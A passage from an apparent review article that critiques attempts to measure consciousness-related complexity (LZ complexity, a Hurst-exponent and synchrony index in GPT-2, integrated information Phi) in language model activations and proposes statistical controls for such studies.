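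But this choice also depends on settings and assumptions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the limit on the number of directions as somewhat arbitrary. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and it may fail to find content in early layers because of its own limitations. It also selects directions by their effect on words, so its success in predicting verbal reports is partly a result of its design. The reasoning experiments are less circular. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model but does not independently replicate the causal tests. Researchers who reject the theory have little reason to prefer this subspace for measuring consciousness.

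The theory may not predict a high LZ score in the workspace layers either. In those layers, the concept at the top of the lens's list tended to stay the same across neighbouring tokens, while in the early layers it changed almost as often as expected by chance. This persistence would tend to lower an LZ score computed over tokens. A researcher who expected more conscious access to mean higher LZ could therefore find lower LZ in the layers that the theory links to conscious access.

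Gurnee and colleagues used a control that would also suit complexity measures. They rotated all the J-space directions together at random, which kept the angles between them but changed the content they pointed to. Some attention components passed on the original directions much more faithfully than other directions, but no comparable group of components did so for the rotated directions. Computing LZ along both the original and rotated directions would show whether the score depends on using the theory's directions.

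## Complexity-style indices applied to language models

Ugail and Howard tested whether an index modelled on measures of brain activity could distinguish kinds of text generation in GPT-2-medium. They did not use LZ, and they state that their index does not measure consciousness or subjective experience. But they had to make most of the choices an LZ study would require, including which layers and units to record and what to treat as time.

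### How the GPT-2 index works

Ugail and Howard recorded 32 randomly chosen coordinates from each of layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 in each 256-token trial. They used the same 128 channels in every trial and rescaled each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

They measured long-range correlation with detrended fluctuation analysis. For each channel, this method adds up the values over time, cuts the running total into windows of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens, subtracts a straight line from each window and measures the remaining fluctuation. The Hurst exponent H describes how fast this fluctuation grows with window length. In long recordings, H is 0.5 for unrelated values and higher if the signal tends to persist. With windows this short, white noise would score a little under 0.6. Ugail and Howard converted the average H of each trial into a score that peaks at 0.7, a value typical of waking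 EEG:

tuned score = exp[−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²)]

They also measured how much the channels' synchrony varied. They kept only fluctuations of 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token, found each channel's phase with the Hilbert transform, and computed R, which is 1 when all phases agree and near 0 when they are scattered. M is the standard deviation of R over the trial. The index is the average of the tuned score and M, each expressed in standard deviations from its mean over all trials. An index of zero is therefore average for this experiment, and adding another condition would change every trial's index.

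Ugail and Howard compared five conditions, with 15 trials each. The reasoning condition used prompts such as a request to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The repetition condition used requests to repeat a word or phrase. The noisy condition used the reasoning prompts at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. For the last two conditions, they damaged the model's top four blocks, either by removing 12 of the 16 attention heads in each block or by adding random noise to the weights.

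| Condition | H | M | Index, all four blocks | Index, blocks 1 and 4 | Index, blocks 7 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 | 0.196 | 0.417 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 | −0.787 | −0.503 |
| Noisy sampling | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 | −0.048 | −0.247 |
| Heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 | 0.444 | 0.115 |
| Noise in weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.219 |

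Reasoning had the highest index over all four blocks. After correction for multiple comparisons, it differed significantly only from noisy sampling (d = 1.82).

### Is the index robust?

Ugail and Howard report that the order of the conditions was stable across layers, with reasoning highest and repetition lowest. But their table shows a different order for blocks 1 and 4, where the damaged model, which had missing heads, scored 0.444 and the intact model scored 0.196. They acknowledge this reversal elsewhere in the paper and suggest that the damaged model's different text caused it.

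That explanation must be right, and it applies to every comparison with a damaged model. A transformer computes its blocks in order for each token, so damage to blocks 20–23 can change the activations in blocks 1–10 only by changing which tokens the model generates and then processes. If both models had processed the same text, all the recorded activations would have been identical. The study therefore shows how the damage changed the text and how the lower blocks responded to that text, but not how damage changes the dynamics of the damaged blocks.

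Ugail and Howard's layer comparison also uses recordings from only the first half of the 24-block model, even though they label blocks 7 and 10 "late".

Another problem is that the synchrony measure, which makes up half of the index, may reflect chance. Even if 128 channels had unrelated phases, R would fluctuate with a standard deviation of √[(4 − π)/(4 × 128)], or about 0.041. The reported values of M, 0.039 to 0.041, are what unsynchronised channels would produce. Ugail and Howard interpret the lower M after head removal as a loss of flexible coordination, but a drop from 0.041 to 0.039 is weak support for that. Recomputing M with 64 channels would help test whether it reflects chance, because unrelated phases would then give about 0.058.

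### Test statistics that do not fit the scores

The means for reasoning and repetition differ by 0.986. The reported standard errors, 0.077 and 0.098, combine to 0.125, which gives a t of about 7.9, but Ugail and Howard report a t of 2.48 (p = 0.026), which was not significant after correction. Similarly, they report an F of 3.75 for their test across all five conditions, but the means and standard errors imply about 22.6.

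A t of 2.48 would make sense if the repetition trials varied about four times as much as their standard error implies. The reported p-value also supports this, because with 15 trials per condition it fits a comparison in which one condition has nearly all the variance. The tuned score does too, since the formula gives 0.98 at the repetition condition's average H but the reported average score is 0.891, so some trials must have had an H far from 0.7. However, the reported interquartile range of the index in this condition, 0.512, is consistent with the smaller standard error. Determining which figures are correct would require the individual trial scores.

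The trials were also not fully independent. Ugail and Howard drew the 15 prompts for each condition at random from a list of 10, so a typical condition contained only about eight different prompts. If two trials with the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error for new prompts would be roughly 30% larger than the usual formula gives. Ugail and Howard recommend that later studies account for the prompt in the analysis.

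### Integrated information from four numbers

Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, used a different family of measures, drawn from integrated information theory. The theory identifies consciousness with Φ, the extent to which a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. Li computed Φ from the vectors that four open models produced as they processed human answers to theory-of-mind tests, which ask what the characters in a story believe or intend. Li predicted that better answers would give higher Φ.

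Getting from these vectors to Φ took several steps:

1. Li replaced each answer token's vector with a weighted average of the question's token vectors, so that the series reflected the answer in its context.
2. Single answers were too short, so Li joined several and used chatbots to write variations on them, aiming for at least 1,000 words for each score on each question.
3. A search over lengths of 50 to 1,000 tokens picked the combination that best met the theory's statistical assumptions, including that the next state depends only on the current one.
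4. Principal component analysis reduced each vector from 4,096 or 8,192 numbers to four.
5. Li binarized each of the four at its own mean, which left 16 possible states, and counted the transitions between them.

The reduction to four elements was necessary because the time needed to compute Φ grows as n⁵3ⁿ for n elements. Eight elements would take about 2,600 times as long as four. Even four elements have 16 states and 256 possible transitions, so a series of 1,000 tokens provides about four observations of each transition.

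Li set three criteria. Better answers had to have higher Φ on more than 80% of a task's questions, the difference had to be statistically significant, and the theory's measures had to predict scores better than a simple summary of the same four-number vectors. That summary combined the first and last vectors of the series with their product and difference, without reference to consciousness.

No case met all three criteria when Li kept the coordinates of the vectors in their original order and shuffled only the order in which the answers were joined. A few deep layers met the first two, but the simple summary usually predicted the scores better. When Li shuffled the coordinates instead, two cases met all three, both from the last layer of Mixtral-8x7B on the same task. Li calls this a tentative indication of consciousness in the representations.

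The result is not even tentative evidence. Principal component analysis gives the same components whatever order the coordinates are in, so shuffling them in the same way for every token should leave Φ unchanged. If the shuffle differed between tokens, it would have destroyed the structure that Li wanted to measure. Li also tested many combinations of model, layer, task and passage, so two successes could easily be due to chance.

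The comparison has little to do with whether consciousness is present, because the people who gave poor answers were as conscious as those who gave good ones. Li accepts that meeting all the criteria would not show that a representation is conscious, and describes the four-element network as hypothetical. The negative result is also limited, because Φ might differ in the thousands of dimensions that the analysis discarded.

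### Testing a measure where the answer is known

Calculating M for unrelated phases is a simple way to test a measure on a case where the answer is known. Van Rooyen proposes making such checks before trusting any decision from a brain test applied to a language model. In his "cross-entropy audit", researchers score competing statistical models by how well they predict held-out data. They also state five choices: the models, how they fit them, what counts as one independent sample, what the uncertainty interval describes and how they reach a decision. Finally, they run the whole test on simulated data and count the wrong decisions.

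His example is the two-state test from the previous section. In the original experiment, people listened for a vowel in noise. The planned version for language models replaces the loudness of the vowel with the number of clues in a text. The audit did not run a language model. It used simulated datasets, each with 10,752 responses to 64 concepts.

Van Rooyen applied the unchanged statistical models from the human test to 12,000 datasets simulated under twelve settings. All but one of the 989 errors came from the two settings where concepts differed most in their thresholds or in the spread of their responses. The overall error rate of 8% therefore depends on which settings he chose to simulate, and he warns against treating it as a general rate.

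The adapted procedure, which allows for such differences between concepts, avoided these errors. But every simulated dataset came from a model that the procedure could represent, and none of its results were close to the boundary between the two answers. Its 95% uncertainty intervals were too narrow in six settings, and in the worst of these only 22% of them contained the true value, so the procedure can greatly overstate its precision even when all its decisions are correct.

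Standard alternatives did worse on the same simulated data. A test for two separate peaks gave no false positives on smooth data but detected only 18 of 600 true two-state datasets. A common comparison between one and two bell curves wrongly favored two in 5,577 of the 12,000 smooth datasets.

LZ is not a method for choosing between statistical models, so van Rooyen's scoring method would not apply to it directly. He also does not claim that the audit extends to other kinds of test. His simulations could be adapted, though, by using a known entropy rate instead of a known number of states. Researchers could generate artificial activations with the same number of tokens, units and texts as their study, including outlier dimensions, drift and units that are rarely active. They could then count how often the pipeline ranks two conditions wrongly or finds a difference where none exists. They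 should also check whether the uncertainty intervals are wide enough when several trials share a prompt. Showing that a high score indicates consciousness would require separate evidence.

### Controls for a study of a real network

Simulations cannot reproduce everything that happens in a trained model, so a study also needs controls on the model itself. An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights would show how much of a result comes from the text, because it still turns a repeated word into similar activations and a varied passage into varied ones. If LZ separates reasoning from repetition equally well in the untrained network, the difference is not evidence of anything the model learned. Random weights can also change the size of the activations, so researchers should add a second control with the trained weights shuffled within each matrix.

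The input vectors provide an even simpler control. Before the first block, a model only looks up a fixed vector for each token, without combining information from different tokens. A difference between conditions already present in these vectors comes from the choice of words.

Ugail and Howard recommend matching output entropy, the Shannon entropy of the model's predictions for the next token, across conditions. Their own conditions differed greatly in output entropy because they used temperatures of 0.7 for repetition, 2.5 for noisy sampling and 1 for the rest. For example, if a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but it falls to 0.25 at 0.7 and rises to 0.87 at 2.5. Researchers could adjust the temperature until the average entropy is the same in each condition. They should also compute LZ on the tokens, because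 two texts with the same average output entropy can still differ in how often they repeat whole phrases. To compare intact and damaged models, researchers can avoid the problem by giving both the same text, and they should also record the damaged blocks.

Researchers should also recompute the index after several random rotations of the residual stream and report whether any difference between conditions appears only along the original axes.

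Reporting results for every layer would have revealed the reversal in GPT-2 immediately and shown whether it continued in the upper half of the model. With 24 layers and a significance threshold of 0.05, about one layer would show a difference by chance, so researchers need to correct for the number of layers or name the important ones in advance. They can then combine layers, rotations and thresholds in a multiverse analysis. The complete residual stream for all 75 of Ugail and Howard's trials is about 470 million numbers and fits in less than 2 gigabytes, so storage is not an obstacle for a model of this size.
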